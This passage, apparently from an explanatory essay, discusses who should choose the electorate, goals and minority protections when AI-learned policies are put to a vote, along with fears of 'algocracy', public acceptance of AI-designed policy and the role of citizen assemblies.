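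With learned policies, members could also earn money by predicting each other's mistakes. If a misleading chart fools everybody, a member can predict the vote correctly while misjudging the policy. The theory assumes that each member can discover their true interests at some finite cost, which might not be true when the policy is a complicated neural network. Betting gives members a reason to study a policy, but they still need to be able to understand it.

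### Who chooses the voters and the goal?

Before a vote, somebody has to decide who can take part. Suppose 70% of a town's 10,000 voters support a tax to pay for flood defences, along with 40% of 15,000 voters in nearby villages and 30% of 5,000 voters downstream. The town and the villages together would approve the tax with 52%. Including the voters downstream would reduce support to 48%, and the tax would fail.

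If everyone a policy affects is invited to vote, people it barely affects could outvote those who bear most of the burden, and children and future residents still couldn't vote. Tacchetti and colleagues note that researchers also have to choose whom to include when they sample people to train a policy. They suggest selecting people with a stake in the decision, or using machine learning to help draw a representative panel.

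Somebody must also choose the program's goal, including any minimum payout and the weight λ. An and Du ask who should make such choices for learned voting rules, and how to make them transparent and open to challenge. One fairly easy step would be to publish the results for several weights, as in the table above, so people can see how many votes a policy loses at each level of protection.

Letting the majority choose the level of protection is risky, because it could choose none. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 people to choose between hypothetical decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, for bank loans and pretrial release. People gave the most weight to low rates of loan default and crime, and the least to fairness. The study measured fairness as the difference between white people and minorities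 in how often the decision-maker wrongly treated them as a risk. The result suggests that a popular goal can leave minorities unprotected, though participants weren't choosing protections for a vote.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar objection to Anthropic's experiment with a collective constitution for its AI. It argues that the experiment, though promising, cannot balance democracy with minority rights. The paper draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that judges should give less weight to the majority's wishes when minority rights are at stake. A court or an existing law could set the minimum rights that a learned policy must respect. This would limit what the majority can do and give unelected judges more power over the result.

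### Research method or government?

Tacchetti and colleagues describe a fear of "algocracy", in which machines decide society's rules instead of citizens deciding them by vote. A vote on a learned policy addresses only part of this fear. Citizens can reject the policy, but by then other people have chosen its goal and training data, and a program has discarded thousands of alternatives.

Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government", and they would leave the final decision to elected representatives. This safeguard depends on representatives being willing to reject a policy, which could be difficult if it has won a large share of the vote and nobody in the legislature understands how the program found it.

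There is also a good case for using the method more widely. Koster and colleagues point out that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative, and that training on votes means they don't have to choose the goal. People who write policies by hand have biases and interests too. A learned policy can at least be tested repeatedly against rivals before anyone has to live under it. Tacchetti and colleagues add that the ethical problems arise whenever governments use data or algorithms to make policy, and that research can reveal the risks. The best places to start are probably ones where mistakes do little harm and people can leave. Koster and colleagues suggest managing queues in amusement parks and rewarding contributions to online communities.

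Good results might not be enough to make people accept such policies. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) found that people value impartiality in decisions about scarce resources and consider AI more impartial than humans, yet still prefer humans to make those decisions. People may object less if a program only designs a policy and voters decide whether to adopt it. The ballot should still state that AI designed the policy, even if the policy loses votes as a result, because hiding this would deny voters a choice that many of them seem to care about.

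Official uses of AI in public participation are already common. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung and the OECD studied 50 cases in 22 countries. The foundation's summary, *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), lists nine kinds of use, including summarising comments, translation, moderation and simulation, but designing the policy that people vote on is not among them.

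In a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's notice for a November 2026 event about the project.

A similar assembly could choose the electorate, the minimum payout and the rivals before a program begins training. This would give citizens a say in decisions that a final vote can't easily change. But an assembly of 40 is too small to protect minorities by itself. In a simple random draw, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about a 45% chance of getting no members.
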